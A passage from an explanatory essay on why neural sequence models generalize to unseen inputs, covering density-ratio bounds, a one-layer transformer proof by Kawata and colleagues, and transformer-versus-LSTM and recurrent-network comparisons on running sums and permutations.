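None of these training distributions includes sequences with unequal gaps, so test sequences with unequal gaps have an infinite density ratio under all of them. The density-ratio bound therefore gives no guarantee on either side of the thresholds, although the model makes some errors on only one side. More varied training data prevented these errors, even though it also contained no sequences with unequal gaps.

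R depends only on the training data, which a defender of a broader coverage theory could cite as support. But Kawata and colleagues derived R by working out how two particular procedures compete in a particular network. A different network might have other shortcuts, and another measure of variety might then determine the outcome.

The proof also relies on major simplifications. It covers a one-layer transformer that receives the previous token as part of each input and is trained with one large update to each of two sets of weights. In experiments, Kawata and colleagues found a similar but more gradual change in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training. Their task involves copying rather than state tracking, but a similar effect might have helped the taxi models trained on random walks. A plan made at the start of a ride is little use for predicting random turns, so training would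 have favoured updating the taxi's position.

### Running sums and permutations on the equal-data test

Ebrahimi and colleagues' results allow an unusually clean comparison of the transformer and the LSTM on equal data. With m = 5, lengths up to 20 and the state at each number, both networks can learn the training lengths almost perfectly. When both were trained on the largest dataset, the LSTM was perfect on sequences twice as long, while the transformer did no better than chance. The longer sequences have an infinite density ratio for both networks, so the difference must come from what each one learned. Unfamiliar positions may contribute to the transformer's failure on longer sequences, but they can't explain its low sharing factor, which was measured within the training lengths.

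Networks with the same design can also differ in how long a sequence they can handle. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) compares recurrent networks across random seeds. Those with more flexible, state-dependent updates handled sequences of 1,000 inputs with every seed. Among those with simpler updates, most of the networks that could go beyond the training length reached different lengths with different seeds.

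Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on a mixture of examples with different numbers of worked steps, each with a token that indicated the length of the answer. The same model could then answer directly or write out every step, which allowed a comparison with identical weights. On the inputs with more large numbers, these models did better when they wrote out every step.
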